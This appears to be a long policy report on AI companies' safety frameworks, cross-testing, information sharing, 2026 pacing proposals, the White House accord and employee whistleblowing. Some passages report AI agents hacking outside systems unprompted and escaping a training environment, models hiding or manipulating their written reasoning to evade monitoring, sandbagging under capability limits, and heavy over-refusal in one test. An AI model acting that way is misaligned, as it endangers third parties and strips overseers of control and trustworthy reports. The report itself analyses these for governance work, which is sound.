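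The frameworks were especially weak on the points that would decide whether a company stopped. All twelve companies scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would accept, since each company can decide for itself what words such as "severe" and "acceptable" mean. Most used phrases like "may consider" when they discussed pausing, and final decisions usually rested with executives.

The table compares the two studies' results for eight companies. The governance score, one part of the framework assessment, covers who makes decisions about risk, who can challenge them and who checks the work.

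| Company | White House commitments | Governance in its safety framework |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 83% | 35% |
| Anthropic | 80% | 49% |
| Google | 77% | 12% |
| Microsoft | 73% | 25% |
| Amazon | 67% | 21% |
| Meta | 67% | 15% |
| Nvidia | 50% | 23% |
| Cohere | 43% | 7% |

Google did well in the first study and badly in the second. Its AI laboratory, Google DeepMind, named three internal councils in one version of its framework and replaced their names in the next with "appropriate governance function". Google may not have changed anything internally, but outsiders can no longer tell from the framework who is responsible.

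Both sets of scores come from documents, so a company could score high because it writes well, or low because it keeps its careful work private. Stelling and colleagues also note that companies that don't build the most capable models may find it easier to make ambitious promises, because they face less pressure to act on those promises. Companies outside the leading five earned the best score on 16 of the 65 criteria.

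### Promises that depend on what rivals do

Several frameworks allow a company to relax its safeguards if its competitors are less careful. Stelling and colleagues found that version 3 of Google DeepMind's framework, unlike version 2, let the company consider how much risk a model added relative to competitors' models. Meta's threshold applied only if a model would "uniquely" make a threat possible, so a model no more dangerous than one already available would not cross it. Anthropic wrote that it might lower its safeguards if a competitor went ahead without equivalent ones, because "the incremental increase in risk attributable to us would be small".

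The reasoning is sound for one company at one moment. If a dangerous ability is already available to everybody, withholding another copy protects hardly anyone and may let the least careful developer take the market. But it can go wrong when every company reasons this way. Suppose two companies take turns releasing models, and each allows itself 5% more risk than its rival's last model. After ten releases the risk has grown by 63%, although neither company has broken its own rule. Cooperation in Fischbacher and Gächter's experiments declined in much the same way.

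In 2026, version 3 of Anthropic's safety policy dropped the company's commitments to pause unilaterally. Anthropic had already replaced one commitment to pause with a promise to "act promptly to reduce interim risk to acceptable levels", according to *Silent Revision* (2026), a study of undisclosed changes to safety frameworks. The company said it wanted "more realistic unilateral commitments" that it could achieve in the current environment, and it separately listed the risks it thought the whole industry had to address together.

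Gan's model supports part of this argument, since one lab's restraint hurt that lab and was much less effective than a common rule. But Anthropic had called its original policy "a first-of-its-kind public commitment", so it knew at the time that its rivals had not made the same promise. It may have hoped they would follow. Many did publish frameworks, but most kept their discretion over whether to pause, so Anthropic had little reason to expect them to stop if it did. In Bicchieri's terms, Anthropic had offered to follow a norm, but the expectations needed to sustain it never formed.

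Anthropic at least published its reasons at length. When xAI revised its framework in August 2025, it changed "would" to "may" in several places and dropped a commitment to have outsiders test its safeguards. Stelling and colleagues found no clear justification for these changes. Rivals may learn what could persuade a company to renew a promise if it explains why it can't keep that promise alone, while without an explanation they may only learn to expect less of it.

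### Testing each other's models

Rival companies have sometimes worked together on safety without a general agreement to slow down. In summer 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their own safety tests on each other's released models, with some of the usual safeguards relaxed, and both published the results. Anthropic reported that OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing than its own models to help with simulated misuse, while OpenAI's reasoning model o3 did well. OpenAI reported that Anthropic's models refused up to 70% of the questions in one test of factual accuracy, which limited their errors but made them less useful.

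A rival's tests are valuable because developers can miss faults that their own tests weren't designed to find. The exchange was also fairly safe for both companies, because customers could already use the models and each company exposed its models at about the same time, so neither had to trust the other for long.

OpenAI and Anthropic discussed a more formal arrangement in 2026. Wallstreetcn's *报道：OpenAI和Anthropic正在洽谈相互进行压力测试*, which summarizes The Information's *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other's AI*, describes a legally binding agreement under which each company would have searched the other's models for flaws and dangers. It would have covered models already on sale but not unreleased ones, and each company would have promised not to keep the other's data. Ehsan (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Almost Agreed to Test Each Other's AI*, reports that the companies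 reached the contract stage and then abandoned the deal for unknown reasons.

Ehsan suggests possible obstacles to cross-testing. A tester learns where a competitor's model is weak and could use the model's answers to train a cheaper imitation. Warnings also create legal risks. Elon Musk, who has proposed similar tests, said a company's liability would be "enormous" if it released a model after a rival had raised an alarm. A company that avoids testing has no such warning on file, so Ehsan argues that cross-testing will probably work only if a rule requires it of every company.

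These obstacles only partly explain why this deal failed. Anyone who pays for a released model can already collect its answers, and a warning about a model on sale comes too late to affect the decision to release it. The obstacles are much greater for unreleased models, where a test could do the most good. Using independent evaluators instead of rivals would not remove the legal risk, because their warnings would create the same record.

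### Sharing information about danger

Companies exchange most safety information less visibly than this. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024. The Forum publishes technical reports on subjects such as implementing a safety framework. Amazon's safety framework describes using the Forum to share "threat patterns and indicators" and responses to them. In its own framework, Anthropic promises to tell the Forum about worrying biological, chemical or nuclear capabilities.

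Outsiders can see that these channels exist but not how much information companies share through them. Wang and colleagues credited seven companies with taking part in a forum that shares information on risks, largely because they belonged to this one. Companies have a clear interest in sharing some of this information, since an attacker who succeeds against one model may try the same method on others. They have less reason to tell rivals about a failure that affects only them, even if the rivals could learn from it.

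Fear of competition law may also discourage sharing, because rivals who coordinate can be suspected of fixing prices or limiting supply. OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, said in September 2026 that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google on safety for several weeks and needed no antitrust waiver. Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026) also describes a bill by two senators to protect companies that exchange information about loss of control over AI systems, cyber and biological threats, and Chinese attempts to steal data. If Lehane is right, the bill would mainly reassure cautious lawyers. Huxiu reports that the three companies also want to set up a standards body but disagree about whether it should test models itself or leave that to others.

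### Keeping models' reasoning readable

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, which lets developers look for signs of deception or dangerous plans. In July 2025, researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other organizations jointly asked developers to study what keeps this reasoning readable, and to consider its readability when they train and release models. For example, a company that rewards a model for harmless-looking reasoning may teach it to hide dangerous plans.

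Keeping models' reasoning readable is a technical norm among people who do the same kind of work, and it had a promising start. It helps companies find faults in their own models, and at first it required little sacrifice.

Several developers have published research on how well they can monitor reasoning, which is the easier part of the norm to keep. It is much harder to tell whether any of them has accepted a slower or weaker model to keep its reasoning readable, because companies keep most details of training secret and often show users only a summary of the reasoning. A model may also learn to solve harder problems without writing the steps down, so readability could decline without anyone deciding to give it up. The norm will face a real test if a less readable method gives one company a large advantage.

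### Which promises companies keep

Companies seem more likely to keep a promise when it requires little of them, when outsiders can see whether they have kept it, and when keeping it helps them. Wang and colleagues' results for individual parts of the White House commitments mostly fit this pattern.

| What companies promised | Companies with public evidence of it, out of 16 |
|---|---|
| Report what their models can do | 16 |
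| Join a forum or other mechanism for sharing information | 16 |
| Share information with other companies | 9 |
| Share information with the government | 2 |
| Test for all the kinds of risk listed | 2 |
| Run a program to detect insider threats | 1 |
| Help citizens understand the technology | 0 |

When companies report what their models can do, they also advertise them. All 16 companies met the requirement to join a forum by belonging to a government-run consortium, but only two showed that they shared non-public information with the government. The chemical companies in Responsible Care had also been selective about which commitments they met.

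The last row is a problem for this explanation, since teaching the public about AI would be fairly cheap and good for a company's image. The results also lean toward visible work partly because the researchers could only count what companies had published. They found only one company that watches for insider threats, but others probably do too.

Other cases support the explanation better. The 2025 tests were public, took little effort and were useful to both companies. The promises to step aside for a rival and to pause alone would have required major sacrifices, and the companies dropped them before they had publicly acted on either. A high compliance score is also less impressive than it looks, because companies would have done many of the things they promised anyway. Wang and colleagues recommend asking companies to report what they changed because of a commitment, which would be more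 informative than a list of everything they do that fits it.

### Are the promises public relations?

Wang and colleagues warn that a public commitment can make a company appear to have taken significant action when it has changed nothing. It may also make legislators think a law is less urgent. Critics of OpenAI make a similar charge in *OpenAI Report Card*, a website that grades the company on a 2025 agreement with California's attorney general. The agreement gave the nonprofit that controls OpenAI a year to add a director who did not also sit on the board of the business. The nonprofit appointed Paul Christiano, who has a background in AI safety, about six weeks before the deadline. The critics suggest the timing looked like a PR move during an uproar over safety, and conclude that OpenAI met the agreement's minimum requirement but not its intent.

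The critics may be right about the motive, but OpenAI did what it had agreed to do, and they could check this easily because the agreement specified a number of directors and a date. A promise made for publicity can still restrain a company later if it is precise enough for others to notice a breach and somebody has the power to respond. Even the weaker promises have helped people detect changes, since they could show that xAI and Google DeepMind had softened their frameworks only because the earlier versions were public.

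California can now fine a large developer up to $1 million for each violation of its own safety framework. Stelling and colleagues note that it is still unclear what would count as a violation. The fine is also small for a company like Anthropic, whose value Desmarais put at $800 billion in April 2026. A public finding that the company had broken its word might hurt it more.

A law that punishes only broken promises gives companies a reason to promise less. A company that commits to a specific response at a specific threshold takes a legal risk that a rival can avoid by writing "we may consider pausing." The European Union's code of practice for AI addresses this by requiring signatories to include specified elements in their safety frameworks. Signing is voluntary, but signatories can use the code to show that they comply with the EU's AI law, which gives companies a reason to accept more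 demanding terms.

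## Attempts to agree on a slower pace of AI development

A company can follow its safety framework and still build its next model as fast as it can. Since 2023, researchers and later the leaders of AI companies have tried to agree on a slower pace for the whole field. By early December 2026, they had produced several statements and one signed accord, but no binding limit on the pace of development.

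### Two appeals from outside the companies

In March 2023, shortly after OpenAI released GPT-4, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter calling on all AI laboratories to pause training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Tens of thousands of people signed, including Elon Musk and the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio. No leading developer announced a pause, and Musk launched a competing developer, xAI, that July.

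In October 2025, the same institute published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence, AI that would outperform people at nearly all mental tasks. The ban would last until scientists broadly agreed that superintelligence could be safe and controllable, and the public strongly supported building it. Development continued, but the idea gained some political support. By September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders was pushing to force a pause and make the most advanced AI illegal, according to Berkowitz's *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (2026). Like the Asilomar principles, both appeals gave companies little reason to expect their rivals to hold back.

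Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that a pause made little sense in 2023 because developers would not have known what to do with the extra time. The models of 2023 could not act coherently as agents or deceive people significantly, so researchers could have learned little from them about how later models might misbehave. This is a fair point about experiments, but slowing down also requires institutions. Three years later, employees of the leading companies complained that the world still lacked the tools to slow AI development, and much of the work on those tools did not have to wait for better models. Waiting may also make an agreement harder to sustain, since firms in Fudenberg and Koh's pacing model may break an agreement that they would have kept if they had made it earlier.

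### Employees ask for a way to slow down

In June 2026, Sam Altman and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief executive and chief scientist, called for an international body that could slow frontier AI development if necessary. The Decoder's *OpenAI now says "entirely automating everything is not the future we want"* reports that they also backed away from OpenAI's goal of building a fully autonomous AI researcher by March 2028.

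The employees' statement, *Pacing the Frontier*, followed in July. Its 1,386 signatories warned that automated AI research could speed up progress until nobody could understand or control the resulting systems, and that competition discouraged each company and country from slowing down alone. They asked the US government to "support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools" that would let the world "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They did not ask anyone to slow down yet, so someone who thought a slowdown would probably be unnecessary could still sign.

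The signatories included Amodei, Pachocki, Jared Kaplan of Anthropic, Shane Legg of Google DeepMind and Shengjia Zhao, the chief scientist of Meta AI. Surveys of AI researchers seldom reach people with this much influence over what companies build. Another signatory, Ilya Sutskever of Safe Superintelligence, which he heads, warned that pacing would work only if it were international and that doing it badly could make things worse.

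John Schulman, the chief scientist of Thinking Machines, said he signed because the statement "helps establish common knowledge about the possible need for coordination mechanisms". A fact is common knowledge when everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone else knows it, and so on. Suppose engineers at two companies want a way to slow down, but each group assumes the other would dismiss the idea. A public list of signatories shows both groups that they were mistaken, and each knows the other has seen the list too, so neither has to be the first to raise the subject.

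This could help with the misjudgments that surveys have found among scientists. But the signatures show only that many people see a possible need for coordination, not whether their companies would slow down if rivals did, which is what each company would most need to know. Schulman also wanted companies to start designing coordination mechanisms voluntarily, before the government became involved.

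### What Pachocki wanted from the field

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on September 3, and Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) describes large improvements in science, coding and cybersecurity. Three days later, Pachocki (2026), in *An Alien Mind*, wrote that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at maximum speed "for much longer". He hoped voluntary slowdowns would become common until there were shared safety standards, which outside auditors, governments or international bodies could enforce.

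One of Pachocki's reasons was that OpenAI was losing its main way of monitoring its models, which was reading their written reasoning. Models increasingly mix this reasoning with messages to people and other AIs, which developers have to supervise. They have also become better at manipulating their own reasoning and can solve more problems without writing any down. He expected progress to depend more and more on whether developers could trust their monitoring.

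He considered the need for defenses the strongest argument for training much smarter models quickly, because companies may need powerful, well-behaved AI to secure computer systems and stop rogue agents. But he added that this need must not become an excuse for recklessness.

Pachocki also described how the collective action problem affected OpenAI. He expected AI to take over more and more of its own development, a process called recursive self-improvement. OpenAI was directing its research toward this because he believed it was the only way to stay at the frontier. He stressed that this did not mean he thought the research community should greatly accelerate. He wrote that OpenAI would hold back further scaling on its own "as needed", but didn't specify what would make it necessary.

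### Four companies endorse pacing in one day

Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* on September 12, days after an Anthropic researcher resigned with a public warning. Amodei gave two reasons for slowing down. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. The second was that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had recently attacked outside computer systems, including Hugging Face's, without being asked to. Amodei feared that in six to twelve months a similar but more capable swarm could take over the entire internet.

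He defined pacing as giving companies enough time to align and safeguard their models, with outside evaluators to confirm that they had done so. Training would continue. He proposed three steps:

- **Embedded evaluators.** Every frontier company would admit them, as Anthropic committed to do immediately, whatever its rivals did.
- **Coordination among democracies.** Companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of "unchecked" progress, with help from their governments.
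- **Global coordination.** Democratic governments would seek agreements with authoritarian ones, so far as they could verify them.

Amodei thought that even an extra year or two, if researchers used it well, could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong.

The other leaders responded quickly. Berkowitz reports that Musk wrote "Dario is right" about an hour after the essay appeared. Altman agreed at 12:30 p.m., and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said at 7 p.m. that the direction was correct but the details needed work. Musk had signed the 2023 letter but stayed out of the industry's own more recent calls for a slowdown.

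Connor Martin writes in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint* that the companies seem to see themselves in a prisoner's dilemma, because neither OpenAI nor Anthropic wants to slow down without assurance that the other won't take advantage. If that assurance would be enough, they are closer to an assurance game, and public endorsements could help by making each company more confident that the others would slow down too. But endorsing an essay commits a company to very little, and Berkowitz noted that it was not yet clear whether the companies agreed on what "slow" meant.

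AI stocks fell the week after the talk of slowing down, and Altman said that OpenAI would not go public that year because it had too much safety work to do. Martin sees the market's reaction as a strong incentive against a slowdown, even for companies that sincerely want one.

### The White House accord

On September 29, President Trump and leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists four layers of controls for companies that train and deploy frontier models:

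1. Internal controls monitor what models can do and how well aligned they are, during both training and deployment. They cover cyber, biological and chemical dangers, and companies should ensure that models don't break into other systems.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
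4. An independent committee of the company's board receives reports from everyone involved and makes sure that problems are fixed.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop safety standards. But the accord did not limit the speed of AI development, and it had no legal requirements or penalty for breaking it. Trump called it morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves. Amodei called it only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks treated it as having achieved its goal, according to *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026).

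Like the chemical industry's Responsible Care code, the accord has no penalties, but it calls for outside audits from the start. The board committee could also be useful, because safety warnings could reach directors even if executives ignored them. Basu reports that on the day of the signing, a newspaper revealed that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. If directors ignored such a warning too, the accord would give nobody outside the company the power to act.

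In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed legislation that would go further, covering risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and pacing of the frontier. Amodei still considered stopping or pausing AI development infeasible and undesirable.

### A limit based on perplexity

Limiting the pace of AI development requires something to measure. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* that in November Pachocki published OpenAI's scores on a measure called perplexity and proposed it as a shared metric. Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, built on this proposal on November 30.

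Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. Before each word (or piece of a word), the model assigns a probability to every possible continuation. If *p*₁, *p*₂, …, *p*ₙ are the probabilities it gave to the *n* words that actually came next, then

loss = −(ln *p*₁ + ln *p*₂ + … + ln *p*ₙ) / *n*, and perplexity = *e* raised to the power of the loss.

Suppose a model gave the three words that actually came next probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. The loss is about 1.39 and the perplexity is 4, which means the model was, on average, about as uncertain as if it had been choosing among four equally likely words. A better model has a lower perplexity. Developers measure perplexity after pretraining, when a model learns from a huge amount of text, and before the reinforcement learning that teaches it to solve problems and act as an assistant.

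*OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) describes how Altman and Brockman's limits would work. Companies would agree on how capable AI may become relative to people, and would have to show they had adequate safeguards before passing each threshold. The limits could loosen as safety methods and people's own abilities improved. The first threshold would depend on whether people could still monitor what models do. Altman and Brockman did not say where it should lie, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

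Their condition could be demanding, because Pachocki had reported in September that monitoring was becoming less reliable. The first limit might already be close if companies applied the condition strictly, but it might never stop any of them if each company decided for itself whether its monitoring was good enough.

An agreed numerical limit could still give companies a clear stopping point like the one that helped Barrett and Dannenberg's players cooperate, provided there were a penalty for exceeding the limit.

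### Kaplan's reply

In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) replied on December 4 by publishing Anthropic's loss curve and offering to collaborate on shared measures. He called loss an excellent research tool that can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, which could let companies apply a limit before they turn the model into a product. But he also saw three drawbacks, described in oaoage's Japanese summary, *Anthropic の研究* (2026).

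The most obvious drawback is that loss doesn't reflect what a model gains from reinforcement learning. Kaplan compared the pretraining losses of several models with their scores on AECI, an index of overall capability.

| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss (lower is better) | AECI (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
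| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

A rule against models with a loss below 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which scored 12 points higher on the index. Three versions of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet had almost the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140.

Companies can also shift the number by arranging the training or formatting the test differently. Developers usually want their models to score well, but a limit would give them a reason to make a model look weaker than it was. Finally, a limit on pretraining could push companies toward more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks may be more dangerous.

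These are serious objections to a limit based on loss alone, but they are weaker against Pachocki's proposal, which Kaplan describes as using loss "and other measurements". Kaplan suggests combining measures of overall capability, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. These are closer to what people fear, but they are harder to measure, and companies could argue about how to combine them. Kaplan works for a competitor, so his preferences deserve the same scrutiny as OpenAI's, but his figures still make a convincing case against using loss as the only measure.

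### Statements and model releases

The table lists the main statements alongside the main model releases by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The release dates come from company announcements, press reports and Artificial Analysis, an independent tester.

| 2026 | Statement or agreement | Release |
|---|---|---|
| September 3 | – | OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra |
| September 6 | Pachocki hopes for voluntary slowdowns | – |
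| September 12 | Amodei calls for pacing; Musk, Altman and Hassabis agree | – |
| September 29 | White House accord | – |
| October 28 | – | Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, for selected users |
| November 9 | – | Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 |
| Mid-November | – | OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol |
| November 18 | – | Google's Gemini 4 Neon |
| November 30 | Altman and Brockman propose limits | – |
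| December 4 | Kaplan replies | – |

Within ten weeks of endorsing pacing, all three companies had released new models. Release dates are a poor measure of how fast companies are doing research, so these releases are weak evidence of hypocrisy. A model that reaches customers in November may have finished most of its training before September, so a company could have slowed its research sharply and still released it. A company could also stop releasing models while continuing to do research quickly in private. Extra safety testing delays a release without slowing work on the next model, and a company can release several products based on one trained model.

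According to Constantin, OpenAI says that it paused training and testing of its most capable models in September, after an agent escaped from its closed training environment, and that the pause had "a real competitive cost". If so, this is the clearest case of a company slowing down in these months. But the pause followed an accident at OpenAI itself, and the company still released a new flagship model in November.

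Other figures show how fast research was moving before the calls for restraint. Fortune (2026) reports that in mid-August, OpenAI's researchers were running more experiments each than at any time since the company began counting in January 2025. Some teams had stopped holding office hours for colleagues with technical problems because agents handled much of that work. People still set research priorities, and more than half of the successful tasks that took agents four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention. A fall in experiments per researcher would be better evidence of a slowdown than a gap between releases, though a company might also run fewer experiments because each was larger.

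Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that companies report how much of their AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee the AI's actions, and how they divide their computing power. Anthropic published its own figures and expects them to change if companies coordinate on the pace of development. Regular reports would let outsiders look for that change, but only if the companies kept measuring in the same way.

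### Whether China would catch up

If American companies slow down and Chinese ones don't, the Chinese companies may overtake them. Berkowitz observed that nobody in China was having a similar moment of doubt. Amodei accepts much of this objection. He writes that democracies can slow down only by as much as their lead over authoritarian countries, and that slowing further would create a significant national security risk.

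Suppose that American companies are nine months ahead and slow to two-thirds of their usual speed, while Chinese companies continue at full speed. The lead shrinks by a third of a month every month and disappears after 27 months. In that time, the American companies make 18 months' worth of progress, so they gain nine months for safety work, the same length as their original lead. To gain the year or two that Amodei hopes for, they would need a lead that long, or something that slowed China as well.

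The calculation may be too pessimistic. As Askell and colleagues noted, latecomers can build on the leader's research, so a slower leader may give its followers less to copy. Amodei also wants to preserve the lead by restricting exports of advanced chips to China. But China may be less willing to cooperate on safety with a country that is trying to hold it back.

Amodei ranks possible international agreements by difficulty, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). The easiest would ban a few obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons. An agreement to test models before release, perhaps under a global standards body, would be harder. A speed limit on recursive self-improvement would be harder still. He compares such a limit to Cold War treaties that capped the number of missiles but left each side with a deterrent. He argues that slowing from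 "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast" gives up little strategic advantage.

That may be true if both countries slow down and can verify it, but it is less convincing if one side can cheat, because a small difference in speed can compound when AI is improving itself. The China objection is therefore much stronger against a long American slowdown than against a short one. It is also a reason to seek an agreement with China while the United States still has a lead to bargain with. The two governments have taken a small step by agreeing to set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomed.

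### Whether the leaders are protecting themselves

Rules written by the leading companies might keep smaller ones from challenging them. On the night Amodei's essay came out, Sacks dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. If they didn't, he wrote, "we'll know this was just another bid for regulatory capture", an attempt to turn regulation to their own advantage.

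Sacks's test is unfair in one respect, because a company that would slow down alongside its rivals may sensibly refuse to do so alone, as Gan's model illustrates. A refusal therefore does not prove bad faith. But companies could take some steps alone with little sacrifice, such as publishing measurements or giving outside evaluators access, and their willingness to take these steps is a reasonable test of sincerity.

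*Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) makes a better version of the objection. Karpf agrees with Amodei that commercial competition can cause a race to the bottom, but points out that Anthropic was winning that competition and preparing to go public. Even if Amodei is sincere, he has a financial interest in which rules the government adopts. Karpf questions whether the industry should police itself at all.

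A ceiling on capability, like the one OpenAI proposed, protects the leading company less than a limit on the rate of progress does. For example, the leader might score 100 on a capability index and a challenger 80. If both may improve by at most 10 points a year, the challenger can never catch up while the leader keeps improving at the permitted rate. If no one may exceed 110 until safeguards improve, the leader soon has to wait and the challenger can catch up. A ceiling could also bring more companies close together at the front, which would intensify the race when the ceiling rose.

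Amodei's proposals contain some protection against regulatory capture. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes him as saying that federal law should mostly set a minimum that states are free to exceed, and that complying with it should not shield companies from lawsuits. Companies seeking regulation for their own benefit would probably ask for the opposite. Mowshowitz objects that Anthropic races to the front so that others will copy its safety practices, but its rivals copy the racing too. Amodei concedes that being ahead speeds up the field, but thinks that a leader has more power to raise its rivals' standards.

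### Whether an agreement would be legal

If the largest AI companies agreed to delay better products, customers could argue under American antitrust law that the agreement deprived them of improvements competition would have brought, and a court might not accept safety as a justification. Amodei writes that some useful forms of coordination are legally challenging and will need government support. According to ABC News, Altman said OpenAI didn't have to wait for legislation or an antitrust exemption before addressing safety.

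Both could be right, because they may be talking about different kinds of cooperation. Companies can test their own models more carefully and share information about attacks without agreeing to limit what they sell. An agreement on speed is legally riskier, and the Senate bill to protect companies that share information about AI dangers would not clearly cover it.

Under Pachocki's proposal, as Kaplan describes it, each company would adopt the common limits individually. This might be legally safer than a joint contract, though regulators could still ask whether the companies had reached an understanding. But it would be less reliable, because a company that had promised its rivals nothing could withdraw at any time. A law setting the limits would deal with both problems, since companies would be obeying the government instead of agreeing with each other.

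### What it would take to check each proposal

The July signatories were right that the tools to verify a slowdown did not yet exist. The requirements below are inferred from the proposals, most of which leave verification to be worked out later.

| Proposal | What outsiders would need |
|---|---|
| Six-month pause (2023) | Access to every large computing cluster, and a way to predict whether a model will be more powerful than GPT-4 |
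| Ban on superintelligence (2025) | A testable definition, and somebody to judge whether scientists and the public agree to lift the ban |
| *Pacing the Frontier* | Records of what the US government has done, since the companies promised nothing |
| Shared safety standards (Pachocki) | Written standards, and auditors who can inspect a model before the company trains a larger one |
| Limits on the rate of progress (Amodei) | An agreed measure of progress, a starting point for each company, and access to unreleased models |
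| White House accord | Evidence that all four layers exist, and audit results that people outside the company can read |
| Perplexity limits (Altman and Brockman) | The same secret test text and software for everyone, and access to each large model after pretraining |
| Several measures combined (Kaplan) | Agreed tests for each ability, records of how much AI speeds up research, and ways to detect deliberate underperformance |

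Perplexity is a single number, but companies currently calculate it with their own software, which makes it harder to check than it looks. According to oaoage, Kaplan therefore warns that outsiders can compare the slopes of the companies' curves but not the numbers themselves. An independent evaluator could solve this by running the same test on every company's models. The companies would not have to show their models to each other, and the evaluator could keep the test text secret so that nobody could train on it.

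Research speed is harder to check. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the evaluation group METR reports that it could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the removed details could speed up other developers. That is a legitimate concern, but it means rivals have to trust METR's conclusions without seeing the reasons for them. Even the researchers at METR and Anthropic who had seen the evidence were quite uncertain how to interpret it.

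An evaluator inside a company can inspect only what the company reveals. To find a secret training run, inspectors would need to know where the most advanced chips are and how they are being used. They could track chip sales, visit data centers and compare the computing power a company reports with the electricity it uses. These methods should work best for the very large runs that pretraining requires. They may not detect a better algorithm or an experiment that uses only a small share of a company's chips.

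## How AI researchers and outside evaluators enforce norms inside companies

Employees usually know about a skipped test or a secret training run before any inspector does. They can object, refuse the work, resign or tell someone outside the company. Since October 2026, Anthropic's staff have also been able to tell outside evaluators who work in the company's offices.

### Why researchers have power over employers

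Few people know how to train frontier models, so a company that loses several of them may lose months of progress, and they can easily find work at its rivals. The threat to leave is strongest when many people make it together. In November 2023, after OpenAI's board dismissed Altman, more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to move to Microsoft unless the board brought him back. He returned within days. But these employees were not enforcing caution, and many had a financial reason to want him back, because they owned shares and were waiting to sell them in a deal that valued the company at about $86 billion.

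One person's resignation has much less effect. The company can hire a replacement, who will probably object less to the work, so a series of resignations on principle could leave the company with a less cautious staff. People who leave may also speed up the race between companies. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021, partly because of disagreements about safety, and it became a strong competitor to OpenAI. As AI agents do more of the research, companies may need fewer researchers and have less to fear from losing them.

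Leaving can be very expensive for the researcher. AI companies pay their staff much of their compensation in equity, and employees who leave lose the shares they have not yet earned. If the company is private, they can usually sell the rest only when it arranges a sale. Confidentiality agreements also limit what former employees can say about why they left.

### Google and Project Maven

In 2017, the US Defense Department began Project Maven, which used machine learning to analyze drone footage. Google's part in it became widely known in March 2018. More than 3,000 employees signed a letter telling the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, that Google "should not be in the business of war", and about a dozen reportedly resigned. In June, Google said it would not renew the contract. It also published principles that ruled out building AI for weapons, or for surveillance that violated international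 norms.

The employees made a specific demand that management could meet without changing the rest of the business. Google's share of the contract was reportedly only about $9 million at first, although internal emails suggested that executives expected much more to follow. Other contractors continued the work, so the protest affected Google's conduct more than the Pentagon's capabilities.

In February 2025, Google removed the pledge on weapons and surveillance that the Maven protesters had won. Demis Hassabis and his colleague James Manyika wrote that democracies should lead in the global competition over AI. The pledge was a company policy, so management could rewrite it once they no longer feared a revolt. By then, Google had also become more willing to punish protest. In April 2024, it dismissed about 50 people after sit-ins over a cloud computing contract with the Israeli government.

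### Exit agreements and the "right to warn"

In May 2024, Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that OpenAI had been asking departing employees to sign an agreement never to criticize the company or reveal that the agreement existed. Those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had left because he no longer trusted OpenAI to behave responsibly, refused to sign. He said the shares made up about 85% of his family's net worth.

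Altman apologized and said OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested shares. The company promised not to do so and released most former employees from the agreement. That July, Anthropic, which had used non-disparagement terms in some severance agreements, said it would not enforce them against people who raised safety concerns.

Secret agreements of this kind can also create the pluralistic ignorance described earlier. If former employees keep quiet to protect their savings, their colleagues may wrongly conclude that they had no serious complaints.

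Thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter in June 2024 claiming a "right to warn" about advanced AI. Six of them signed anonymously. They argued that ordinary whistleblower laws were not enough because those laws protect people who report illegal acts, while much of what worried them was legal. They asked companies to:

- stop using agreements that forbid criticism about risks;
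- let staff raise concerns anonymously with the board, regulators and a suitable independent organization;
- support a culture of open criticism;
- not retaliate against people who make confidential information about risks public after other channels have failed.

The last request is the hardest for a company to accept, because an employee who misjudges the danger could give valuable secrets to competitors. But without it, a company could set up a reporting channel, ignore the reports and still punish anyone who went further.

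### What the law protects

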